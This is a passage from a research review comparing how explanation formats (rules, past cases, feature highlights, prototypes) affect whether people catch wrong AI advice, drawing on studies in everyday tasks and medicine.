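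In the proxy task, people performed almost equally well with both formats but said they trusted the AI more with examples. In the actual task, they said they trusted it more with rules, but when its recommendation was wrong, they gave the correct answer significantly more often with examples. Choosing a format by the trust ratings from the actual task would therefore have let more errors through, and performance in the proxy task would not have revealed this difference.

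Trust ratings can mislead partly because they combine how good the system is with how easily a reviewer can check it, which she should judge separately. A format that exposes errors gives people reasons to trust the system less. People may also misjudge what influences them. In the stock-trading experiment, participants ranked the explanation as less helpful than the charts or the AI's prediction, but its format still affected their decisions. In the insulin experiment, people's belief that they could tell when the advice was correct had no significant correlation with how often they decided correctly (r = .146, p = .350).

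Proxy tasks can be useful, because people sometimes do need to predict what a system will do. The first insulin experiment is the relevant evidence for that purpose, and it gives little reason to expect that either rules or past cases would help. But a format that helps people predict a system may not help them catch its errors.

### Results when the AI was wrong

| Study | Task | Formats | People | AI accuracy in the experiment | Effect when the AI was wrong |
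|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | blood-alcohol predictions | none, case, rule | 37 | – | measured convincingness, which was higher for cases than rules |
| van der Waa and colleagues, second experiment | insulin dose | none, examples, rule | 45 | 67% | both formats increased following overall; no separate figures for wrong advice |
| Buçinca and colleagues, actual task | nutrition | examples, rules | – | – | more correct answers with examples than with rules |
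| Cau and colleagues | handwritten digits | none, examples, heat map, sentence | 659 | 50% | far fewer correct answers with examples than with none when the AI was confident |
| Cau and colleagues | reviews | none, examples, highlighted words, word weights | 665 | 50% | no clear difference between examples and the other formats |
| Cau and colleagues | stock trades | none, examples, coloured indicators, threshold rules | 184 | 50% | more overreliance with examples than with rules when the AI was confident |
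| Cau and Spano | loans | no AI, advice only, examples, features, rules, counterfactuals | 288 | 62.5% | people accepted 77% of wrong advice on average; no separate figures for rules and examples |

In the two experiments that compare rules and examples when the AI's advice is wrong, people caught more errors with examples in the nutrition task but more with rules in the stock-trading task. This may be because most people know enough about food to judge whether a similar meal is a fair comparison, while few can judge that from five market indicators. If so, precedents should help a finance reviewer more with taxi rides, which she understands, than with currency hedges, where she would depend on the system's choice of similar cases.

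The stock-trading result also depended on the AI's confidence, which participants could see. A similar past case may be especially persuasive when the system also shows 85 percent confidence. The simplest test would be to repeat the experiment without the percentage and with the real price movement shown next to each past day.

The systems in these experiments were scripts, small neural networks or random forests, which combine many decision trees, and their explanations followed fixed templates. A language model can choose the case, word the rule and add the reasons that participants in the insulin experiment found missing. That could make a correct decision easier to follow, but a model can also write a convincing reason for a wrong rule, such as a limit of 31 degrees when the correct limit is 26.

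## Experiments comparing similar cases with highlighted features

Most experiments on AI explanations have tested feature-based justifications, which standard software can produce for almost any model. Far fewer have compared them with similar past cases. Two that did, published a year apart, seem to have produced conflicting results about which format helps people reject wrong advice.

### Incomes, biographies and birds

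In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people think aloud while making decisions with an AI. Half judged from census data whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The other half read online biographies and guessed whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. Everyone decided 16 cases alone, then the same 16 in a new order with the AI's advice. For eight cases, participants saw feature weights as a bar chart or as highlighted words. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar people in the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction for each and the true answer. The AI was wrong on three cases in each set.

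Working alone, people were right about 60 percent of the time on both tasks. With highlighted features, they were right on 61 percent of the incomes and 64 percent of the biographies. With examples, they were right 71 percent of the time on both tasks, which was better than the AI's 62.5 percent.

Highlighted features and examples both helped when the AI was right, so the difference between them came from the cases where it was wrong. In those cases, accuracy with highlighted features fell below what people achieved alone, clearly for biographies (p < 0.01) and less clearly for incomes (p = 0.09). Examples caused no detectable drop. Chen and colleagues treat these statistics as exploratory because the study had so few participants.

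Casolin and colleagues asked 274 participants to name the species of bird in 12 photos, with a reference image of each species to help them. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and answered again. The AI was wrong on five photos. One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw a map of the pixels that most influenced the suggestion, the two most similar photos from the training data, or those two photos with the important pixels marked.

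| Explanation | First answers correct | Final answers correct | RAIR (switched to correct advice) | RSR (held firm against wrong advice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Features | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

People who saw examples followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but the only significant differences come from pooling the two groups that saw examples. The pooled groups had a RAIR about 17 points higher than the features group and an RSR about 13 points lower than the group without explanations. Their RSR was not significantly lower than the features group's. The group with the combined explanation had the lowest RSR, which pulls the pooled figure down. So the experiment doesn't establish that examples by themselves mislead people more than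 features do. Final accuracy with the two formats was practically the same.

The RSR figures are also rough, because no participant saw more than five pieces of wrong advice and Casolin and colleagues entered 50 percent for anyone who had no case of the relevant kind.

### How far the two studies disagree

Chen and colleagues didn't report RAIR or RSR, but we can calculate both from their counts. Across both tasks, people shown features kept 13 of 31 correct first answers when the AI's advice was wrong, an RSR of 42 percent. People shown examples kept 24 of 38, or 63 percent. RAIR was 71 percent with features and 62 percent with examples. Examples therefore made people rely less on the AI in this study, but more in the bird study.

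Both RSR figures are much lower than any in the bird study. One reason may be that Chen's participants gave their first answers in an earlier round and often didn't recognise the cases when these reappeared, whereas the bird watchers committed to an answer moments before they saw the advice. Some of Chen's participants would also have changed their answers on a second look without any AI, especially on the income task, where a guess is right half the time.

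The studies also used different baselines. Casolin and colleagues compared each explanation with advice alone, while Chen and colleagues compared each with no AI. In Chen and colleagues' study, a drop in accuracy with features could therefore come mostly from wrong advice rather than from the features.

In a larger experiment on the same kind of biographies, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024, *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*) asked 200 people to choose between the same five professions. About half saw only the AI's prediction, and the rest also saw highlighted words. Both groups chose the AI's wrong answer more often than people did without AI, and the increase did not differ significantly between them. The highlighted features in Chen's experiment may therefore have failed to protect participants from bad advice, but they may not have made it more persuasive. Examples might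 still have protected participants, since accuracy held up even though the advice was wrong.

### Past cases that show the AI's mistakes

Chen's participants could see what the AI had predicted for each similar person and whether it had been right. Casolin and colleagues left out both the true species and the AI's prediction to keep the amount of information in the two formats similar, so only Chen's participants could notice that the AI had failed on a similar case.

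The counts in Chen's study make this explanation for the difference plausible. They cover all 156 decisions in which the AI was wrong, half with features and half with examples.

| What people saw with the wrong advice | Decisions | Right when working alone | Right with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 78 | 31 (40%) | 16 (21%) |
| Two examples, AI right on both | 33 | 13 (39%) | 9 (27%) |
| Two examples, AI right on one | 22 | 10 (45%) | 5 (23%) |
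| Two examples, AI wrong on both | 23 | 15 (65%) | 20 (87%) |

Examples helped only in the 23 decisions where the AI had been wrong about both similar people. In the other 55, the share of correct answers fell from 42 to 25 percent, nearly as steeply as with features. The 23 decisions may have been unusual, since people got most of them right even without help. But the pattern fits what participants said. When the AI had been wrong about both examples, nearly all participants became more confident in their own view and came up with reasons why the AI was wrong.

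Errors about both similar people were also a reliable warning in this sample. The AI was right in 130 of the decisions with examples, and it had not been wrong about both similar people in any of them. A single error was much less informative, and people who saw one had to work out which example matched better.

But adding the species names to the bird photos might not have helped. In four of the five cases where the AI was wrong, both similar photos showed the species it had wrongly named. If it mistook a crow for a raven, people would typically have seen two ravens, and labeling them as ravens would only have made the mistake more convincing. In Chen's study, people also did badly when the AI had been right on both examples. The two studies may agree more than they seem to, and differ mainly in how often the past cases gave people a reason to doubt the AI.

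That probably depends on how the system searches for similar cases. Casolin and colleagues picked the photos that produced the most similar activity in the last layers of the network. A network that mistakes a crow for a raven is likely to rate photos of ravens as similar. Chen and colleagues compared the people's data directly, without using the AI's measure of similarity, so the closest match could more easily belong to a class that the AI had missed. The first method gives a reviewer more information about how the AI represents the case, while the second gives her a more independent check on the answer.

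The same choice arises in an expense system. Searching for claims that the system's own model treats as similar to the refused one will mostly find other refusals, while searching by fare, route and hour may find the 80-euro taxi that the company paid for after 22:00. The reviewer would learn most if the record also showed that the system had recommended refusing that claim and a colleague had overruled it.

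### Wang and Yin, and the mushroom studies

An earlier study also fits this explanation. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared how well several formats of AI explanation helped people understand the AI, recognise its uncertainty and trust it to the right degree. The two tasks were predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years and what type of forest covered a piece of land. According to Zhang and colleagues, feature contributions made reliance more appropriate on the task participants knew more about, but not on the other.

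Examples did no better than features. As Chen and colleagues point out, Wang and Yin selected only past cases that the AI had got right. With each new case, they showed one past case where the AI had predicted the same outcome and one where it had predicted a different outcome. People therefore saw cases on both sides, much as the finance reviewer does with the March refusal and the May payment, but they never saw the AI make a mistake. Examples also did badly in the stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues, where people couldn't see the AI's mistakes either, because the past days were shown without the actual price movement.

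Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2022), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, found the opposite when people made decisions about mushrooms with an AI's help. Nearest-neighbour examples improved their decisions more than any other format. Casolin and colleagues report that these examples only helped people identify wrong advice, and that feature-based explanations had no significant effect. The results also varied between mushrooms. Explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a correct one, so the content of a particular example may matter more than the format.

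In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues gave some mushroom pickers both features and examples. These pickers did better than those who got no explanation and trusted the AI more appropriately. In Casolin and colleagues' bird study, the same combination led to the lowest RSR, and they suspect that it overloaded people with information. Combining the formats had no consistent effect across the two studies.

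Past cases can also help without a record of the AI's mistakes. Chen and colleagues discuss an experiment by Kim and colleagues that showed people typical members of each class instead of the closest past cases. People accepted wrong advice less often than with features, perhaps because they noticed that the new image didn't look like the typical ones. The experiment also asked them to rate the resemblance, which made them compare the images.

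### Other possible reasons for the conflict

Neither study varied whether people could see the AI's errors, so the explanation based on visible errors is a hypothesis. An experiment could test it by giving everyone the same wrong advice and independently varying whether the similar cases support that advice and whether people can see those cases' true outcomes alongside the AI's predictions. If the hypothesis is right, showing the outcomes and predictions should help when the AI was wrong on the similar cases, and make no difference or do harm when it was right.

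Thinking aloud is probably the strongest rival explanation for the conflict. People who have to comment on two examples will compare them with the new case, but they may only glance at them when working silently. Casolin and colleagues doubted that the benefit in Chen's study would hold without thinking aloud. But Chen's participants also thought aloud when they used features, and still followed wrong advice. Thinking aloud could therefore explain the conflict only if it helped people more with examples than with features, which is possible because comparing cases takes more work.

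The tasks also differ, because a biography contains many clues that people can interpret. One participant rejected the prediction "teacher" after noticing that the subject and two similar professors all mentioned sophisticated art venues. A layperson who sees two birds like the one in the photo learns mainly that they look alike. Chen's participants also knew more about AI. Of these participants, 73 percent had often used machine-learning tools or called themselves experts, so they may have understood more quickly what two past errors implied.

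Chance could also explain part of the conflict. Chen's result for examples comes from 78 decisions with wrong advice, three from each person. The bird study had about 340 per group, but its main finding on RSR depends on pooling. Neither study is strong evidence for a general ranking of the formats.

People's preferences don't show whether examples or features work better either. Eleven of Chen's participants preferred features, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred features had done better with examples. Some liked the highlights because they sped up reading, but another said the highlights made them "think less".

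In the second part of the bird study, participants saw explanations for four new photos and had to guess the AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong and both similar photos matched its suggestion, people guessed that suggestion correctly about 34 percentage points more often with examples than with features. Examples made the AI's suggestions easier to predict but didn't help people resist them. In the first part, the same clarity may have made the wrong suggestion more convincing.

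### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation can be wrong even when the advice is right, for example if a system correctly identifies a bird but describes the wrong beak. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) tested this with bird identification. They varied whether the explanation was correct, how assertively the AI gave its advice and how much participants knew about birds.

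*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports that incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts. It also describes a later experiment that used written explanations of architectural styles. Incorrect explanations made people perform worse both with the AI and on their own afterwards. A reviewer who keeps reading that the company counts a suburban station as "the same route" might therefore continue to apply that mistaken interpretation after the system is removed.

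Morrison and colleagues presented features as text and examples as images, and avoided comparing the two directly because they conveyed different information. Their study is therefore evidence about the harm of bad explanations in general. Casolin and colleagues add that the AI was considerably more accurate than many participants, so following it was often a good strategy regardless of the explanation.

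It is less clear how accurate an explanation needs to be. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* points out that earlier studies mostly compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones, or checked whether technical quality scores correlated with human performance. Neither approach shows whether people understand an AI better as its explanations become gradually more correct. There is therefore little basis for predicting whether reviewers would do much worse with a feature-based justification that is 80 percent faithful than with a perfect one.

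### The cost of checking

People may accept wrong advice simply because checking it takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the cost of checking against its benefit, often without being aware of it. They describe this account in words, but a simple version is that a person checks when

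q × B > C

where q is the chance that checking reveals an error, B is the value of correcting it and C is the cost of the check.

Suppose 5 percent of the expense system's refusals are wrong and a check always reveals the error. If the company values a correction at the 95-euro fare, an average check is worth 4.75 euros, which pays for about seven minutes of work at a labour cost of 40 euros an hour. That is enough time to look up a train in the timetable, but not to search thousands of past claims for a better precedent. If the check catches only half of the errors, it is worth only about three and a half minutes of work.

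Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. In the first experiment, with 340 people, half also saw the AI's path highlighted in the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. In small mazes, people could easily find the exit themselves, so the path saved them little work. The path had no clear effect in medium mazes either. In a second experiment, people got the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". The list contained the same information but was tedious to follow, and people relied on wrong suggestions as much as if they had got no explanation.

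The researchers then made the errors as obvious as they could by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted any of their three wrong suggestions, but with so few people the true acceptance rate might still be a few percent. In another experiment, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the account predicts.

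These results fit Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer, which a path through a maze does and highlighted words usually don't. The two visible errors in Chen's study may also have worked so well because they were easy to check, as people could notice them at a glance, like the blue path.

### Easy and hard decisions

Zhang and colleagues found that features reduced overreliance only on easy decisions. This need not contradict the maze experiments, because the studies used "hard" in different senses. A large maze takes more effort than a small one, but it still has one exit that anyone can confirm. The hard biographies were no longer than the easy ones, but more than one profession seemed plausible for each.

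They measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most popular of the five professions. Difficulty is 0.2 if 84 percent agree and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. The 14 biographies with wrong predictions had difficulties from 0.1 to 0.66.

On the easiest biographies, people agreed with the AI's wrong answers less often when they saw highlighted words. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder and reversed on the hardest ones, where people who saw highlights agreed with wrong answers slightly more often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people need some idea of the right answer before they can use the highlights to check the AI's answer.

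The title of their paper states the finding more firmly than the statistics support. The change with difficulty was significant for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). When the researchers divided the biographies into easy, medium and hard and measured how far each form of advice moved people from their unaided answers, features made no significant difference in any group. They also tested only one task, so the result needs replication.

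In the finance department, checking whether a strike stopped the trains is like solving a large maze. It may take a while, but there is a definite answer, and a link to the right timetable would make it much faster to find. Deciding whether a train to a suburb counts as "the same route" is more like judging an ambiguous biography. A past decision about a similar station might help the reviewer, if the company had reviewed that decision, but highlighting the word "train" wouldn't. Zhang and colleagues think highlighted features are most useful for large volumes of easy decisions, such as clear cases in content moderation, where a person mainly needs to spot obvious errors.

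### Whether people read the explanation

None of these formats can help a reviewer who doesn't look at it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered this problem by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Depending on their group, they got no explanation or saw the importance of each feature as highlights, a bar chart or text.

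In one round, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option inside an explanation. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent missed it. In 45 percent of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on their second decision.

This doesn't mean that they were careless, because the hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where everyone's first answer was right and the AI agreed, so there was little reason to read on. Final answers that took less than two seconds were correct 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent of those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on harder cases. The cost account would predict this behaviour. In Morrison's study, some people must have read the explanations, because incorrect ones lowered accuracy, so attention seems to depend heavily on the situation.

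More reading did not reliably lead to better checking. People spent about four times as long on their second decision with the written text as without an explanation, and were much more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Participants with no experience of AI switched in 77 percent of cases when the text supported correct advice and in 73 percent when it supported wrong advice. Those with AI experience switched in 51 and 37 percent of cases, so they were somewhat better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Spillner and colleagues did not test past cases, which may take even longer to read.

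People spent only about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with their first answer, and they almost never changed it. That is dangerous when both are wrong, as with claim 10 in the expense example, where the reviewer wanted to refuse a valid claim and the system recommended refusing it. Chen's participants corrected only 3 of 47 of these shared mistakes when they saw highlighted features, but 7 of 8 when they saw two examples that the AI had got wrong. However, they were thinking aloud, and a finance reviewer who already agrees with a refusal may never open the precedents. If the system was overruled on both of the closest past claims, it could display that fact next to the refusal, where she would see it without having to look.

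## Experiments with physicians reviewing AI diagnoses

Most participants in the bird and biography experiments were not experts in the subject. Physicians have years of training in the decisions they review, so they should often have their own idea of the right answer before they see the AI's. If Zhang and colleagues are right that people need such an idea to check an AI's answer, explanations should work better for physicians than for lay people.

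### A box or a typical image

Prinster and colleagues (2024) had 220 physicians diagnose eight chest radiographs with advice from a simulated AI. Of these physicians, 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine, and most were still in training. Each opened a radiograph, then saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, which ranged from 65 to 94 percent. They could accept the advice, edit it or discard it. The advice was wrong on two radiographs, chosen at random for each physician, and right on the other six.

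Some physicians got a feature-based justification, which was a box around the part of the radiograph that had informed the AI's diagnosis. The others got a simple case-based justification, which was a typical radiograph of the condition the AI had diagnosed, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. Three radiologists made both kinds of justification by hand.

| | Box | Typical image |
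|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was right | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |
| Average time on the advice when the AI was right | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Average time on the advice when the AI was wrong | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

Boxes clearly led to better diagnoses than typical images when the AI was right (adjusted p < 0.001). When it was wrong, the difference was not significant (p = 0.39), and Prinster and colleagues warn that they may have had too few cases to detect one. A rough calculation from the counts, which treats every reading as independent, gives a 95 percent interval for the difference from about 6 points in favour of boxes to 11 points in favour of typical images. It is therefore unclear which format helps physicians catch more errors. When the AI was wrong, about three quarters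 of the diagnoses were also wrong with either format. No group worked without the AI, so physicians might have made some of those mistakes anyway.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites the experiment as showing that feature-based explanations make radiologists more accurate than prototype-based ones. They do so only when the AI's advice is correct. If an AI were right about 90 of 100 radiographs, then at the rates in the table, physicians would correctly diagnose about 86 of the 100 with boxes and 79 with typical images. In both groups, though, they would correctly diagnose only two or three of the ten that the AI got wrong.

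Two radiographs account for about half of the boxes' advantage, which shrinks from 7.5 points to 3.7 without them. When the AI correctly reported a rib fracture, 64 percent of physicians got the diagnosis right with a box, compared with 46 percent with a typical image. For a hiatus hernia, the figures were 97 and 80 percent. A box shows a physician where to look for the break, which a picture of another patient's broken rib can't do. Physicians caught no more errors with boxes, however, even though a box around an unremarkable area should have exposed wrong advice.

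A single typical image is also a limited form of precedent. When the AI was wrong, the image showed a typical case of the wrong diagnosis, so it seemed to support the mistake. Physicians saw no similar patient with a different diagnosis and no record of the AI's earlier mistakes. The result may therefore not apply to a system that shows several similar cases, including some that count against its advice.

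### Simple trust

Prinster and colleagues combined speed and agreement in a measure they call simple trust, which is roughly

simple trust = agreement with the advice ÷ seconds spent on it

Disagreement counts as negative, so a physician who completely rejects a diagnosis after 10 seconds would score −10 percent per second. A physician who fully accepts it would score 10 after 10 seconds, or 2.5 after 40 seconds.

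Simple trust was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. Quick agreement saves time when the advice is correct, and gives physicians less chance to talk themselves out of the right diagnosis. But when the advice is wrong, it lets an error through before anyone has looked hard for it. Prinster and colleagues therefore warn that boxes could increase overreliance.

The warning is reasonable, but simple trust, which the researchers describe as reliance without verification, could also reflect a quick check. Looking at a marked spot naturally takes less time than comparing two radiographs. Higher simple trust in wrong advice also didn't come with a detectable loss of accuracy. Physicians could reopen the full radiograph after seeing the advice, so counting how often they did this before agreeing might better show whether they had checked.

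The format made no detectable difference to how useful the physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

### Similar skin images for every diagnosis

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) tested a much fuller set of precedents. They asked 302 people, mostly dermatologists and dermatology residents, to choose among seven diagnoses for images of skin lesions, first alone and then with help from an AI. One kind of help was the AI's probability for each diagnosis. Another was a search for similar past images, which returned the four closest matches for each of the seven diagnoses, and the physician drew her own conclusion from them.

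The probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6 to 77.0 percent, while the similar images brought no improvement. People needed 16.5 seconds per lesion with the images and 4.6 seconds with the probabilities. They enlarged few of the images, and even fewer as the experiment went on.

This search avoided the main weakness of the typical radiograph because it showed cases for every possible answer. But that meant showing 28 small pictures on a website designed for phones. A finance reviewer who got 28 past claims with every refusal would probably stop opening them too. Showing the best case on each side, as HYPO does, would take much less of her time. Tschandl and colleagues also acknowledge that another design might work better.

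In a follow-up with 155 people, the researchers altered the probabilities so that the AI favoured a random wrong diagnosis. The median gain in accuracy of 9.5 percent became a median loss of 6.3 percent. They didn't run this test with similar images, so it can't show whether such precedents would have protected participants from the faulty AI.

In a later study, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), eight medical professionals who were not experts in reading EEGs classified 100 recordings of brain activity, once with an AI and once without. The AI displayed its probabilities next to a comparable past recording. Average accuracy was 47 percent without the AI and 71 percent with it. The past recordings may have helped, but no one was shown the probabilities alone, and these may have produced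 the whole gain, as they did with skin lesions.

### A past case for each attribute

Radiologists judge whether a lung nodule is malignant partly by attributes such as how round it is and how sharp its edge is. Proto-Caps, an AI model from Ulm University, first scores these attributes and then uses them to rate malignancy from 1 to 5. To support each attribute's score, it can show a prototype, the past nodule that most resembles the new one in that respect. This is more specific than citing one whole case, and it resembles the precedents for single steps in Di Florio and colleagues' account of legal decisions.

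In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists to rate 36 nodules with a model's help. For 12 nodules, the radiologists saw only the model's malignancy rating. For another 12, they also saw its attribute scores, and for the last 12, they saw its prototypes as well. The model was wrong on half of the nodules in each set.

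When the model was right, radiologists did best with scores and prototypes together. When the model was wrong, scores alone made little difference, but accuracy fell when prototypes were added. Radiologists also tended to be more confident in a wrong rating when it came with more explanation.

This is the closest test in medicine of what past cases add to a feature-based justification, but it is a weak one. Each format had only 36 readings with a wrong rating, six from each radiologist. The formats were also tested on different nodules, so the ones shown with prototypes may have been harder. The radiologists worked from a single slice without the patient's history, which Gallée and colleagues suspect made them easier to influence.

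In principle, the prototypes could have exposed the errors. If the model wrongly calls a nodule round and shows a round prototype, a radiologist can compare the two and see the mistake. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2025), in *Proto-Caps*, report that the correctness of the attribute scores predicted the correctness of the malignancy rating with 94.1 percent accuracy, which they consider a strong relationship. But the malignancy rating was right about 93 percent of the time, so always guessing "correct" would be nearly as accurate. A radiologist who spotted a wrong attribute may therefore have learned less about the final rating than the 94.1 percent figure suggests.

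Gallée and colleagues now recommend using the explanations mainly while developing and testing the model. In the clinic, they would have the model alert radiologists only when its output indicates that they may have missed a cancer. Radiologists would then see the persuasive prototypes less often, but they would see them in the very cases where the model's assessment differed from their own.

### Wrong lesions and wrong logic

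*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026) looked at which errors an explanation exposes. Ten radiologists each used scans to determine the stage of lung cancer in three patients, based on the main tumour, the lymph nodes and any spread to other parts of the body. They worked alone first, then saw a simulated AI's recommendation, then an explanation. The researchers altered one recommendation per radiologist to create a disagreement.

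Each patient's case came with a different type of explanation. A heatmap marked the areas that most affected the AI's decision, a plot showed how the AI generally grouped lesions, and a decision tree showed its staging rules. In interviews, radiologists found that the heatmap let them check whether the AI had identified the right lesions, but not whether it had classified them correctly. The tree and the plot could reveal faulty logic, such as classifying lesions only by their distance from the main tumour.

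The study is better evidence about what radiologists could see than about what they would do. Only one radiologist changed a stage after seeing an explanation, which was the plot. None changed a stage in the decision tree part, even after the AI's recommendation. Staging also consists largely of applying set criteria, which suits a decision tree unusually well. The researchers did not test similar cases as explanations.

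Radiologists often blamed the explanation when it revealed a flaw in the AI's logic. The plots exposed such flaws well, but most radiologists liked them least, partly because they were hard to read. Six of the ten radiologists preferred the heatmap. A hospital that chose the highest-rated format might therefore drop one that exposes faulty logic.

### Sources cited by a language model

Language models can justify a diagnosis by citing general guidance and past cases together. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answer to the sources it finds. In their experiment, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answer and sources. They rated whether each source supported the system's answer and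 could then change their own answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Overall, RAIR and RSR were both about 64 percent, but both depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one source supported the system's answer.

| | Saw a supporting source | Saw none |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR (switched to correct advice) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| RSR (held firm against wrong advice) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

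Trusting an answer with a supporting source was sensible on average, since the system was right on 92.9 percent of the questions where most physicians saw support and on 65.8 percent of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct diagnosis in 15 of 23 cases. A genuine source may not fit the patient, much as the vaccination case was a real precedent but did not justify the decision in *Buck v. Bell*.

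Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supporting sources, so the table doesn't prove that the sources changed anyone's mind. They told physicians to judge support separately from whether the answer was right, but a physician who already found the answer convincing may have judged the sources more generously. They also didn't report results separately for guidelines and case reports. An experiment that did so, using the same wrong answers for both, would directly test rules against precedents among experts.

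### Whether expertise protects

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Nine found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts to a similar degree, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. Experts tended to trust AI less than non-experts did, and in two studies they were less likely to follow its wrong advice.

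Tschandl and colleagues' experiment shows why this caution can be appropriate. The least experienced people changed their diagnosis in 26 percent of cases and the most experienced in about 15 percent. Experts who were confident in their first diagnosis were usually right and gained nothing from the AI. But the faulty AI misled people at every level of experience, so expertise seems to reduce overreliance but not eliminate it.

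Expertise may also change which format works. Among physicians who got correct advice on the chest radiographs, boxes worked better than typical images for non-radiologists only when the AI reported high confidence, and for radiologists only when it reported low confidence. Prinster and colleagues suggest that a box from a confident AI easily sways non-experts, while experts distrust an uncertain AI that offers only a typical image. But at low confidence the boxes were also less precise and the typical images less clear-cut, so radiologists may have been reacting to a poor example.

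Medical knowledge doesn't necessarily help people notice that an AI is biased. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Biased advice with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The drop combines the effects of the advice and the explanations, so it is not evidence that the explanations themselves did harm.

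### Counting the studies

Physicians generally like explanations, but few researchers have tested whether explanations protect them from errors. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who rated a box combined with a written report highest. Half the participants trusted false diagnoses across the explanation methods tested.

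In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, but only six that explicitly tested safety, for instance with deliberately wrong advice. Two of the six had good results, two had bad results, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Both studies with good results used designs meant to stop clinicians from agreeing with the AI too easily, either by adding friction or by presenting contrasting explanations. In one of the studies with bad results, clinicians followed the AI in 86 percent of the cases it had got wrong.

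Ud Din and colleagues conclude in their review that example-based and concept-based explanations are associated with better results than heatmaps in several studies. This is weak support for precedents because half of the example-based methods they list are counterfactuals, not past cases. They also rate about 60 percent of the studies at high risk of bias, often because very few clinicians took part.

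Jackson and colleagues counted 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations helped in five, made no difference in six and did harm in two. In three studies, they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. The tally combines very different formats, so it can't be used to rank rules, features and past cases. One of the two results counted as harmful is from Tschandl and colleagues' experiment, in which people did worse with similar images than with the AI's probabilities, but no worse than they did alone.

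## Experiments on noticing unfair AI decisions

An AI system can get every fact right and apply its norm correctly, yet still make the wrong decision because the norm is unfair. Noticing such decisions is one of an overseer's three jobs, along with overriding individual errors and predicting what the system will do. Noticing unfairness is harder to test than making a diagnosis, because people disagree about what is fair.

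How fair people think AI decisions are on average is easy to confuse with whether they rate unfair decisions lower than fair ones. Suppose they use a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). If a justification format leads them to give every decision a 3, they are suspicious of the decisions but can't tell which ones are unfair. If it leads them to give fair decisions a 6 and unfair ones a 2, they can tell, even though their average rating may be higher.

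### Forbidden criteria and proxies

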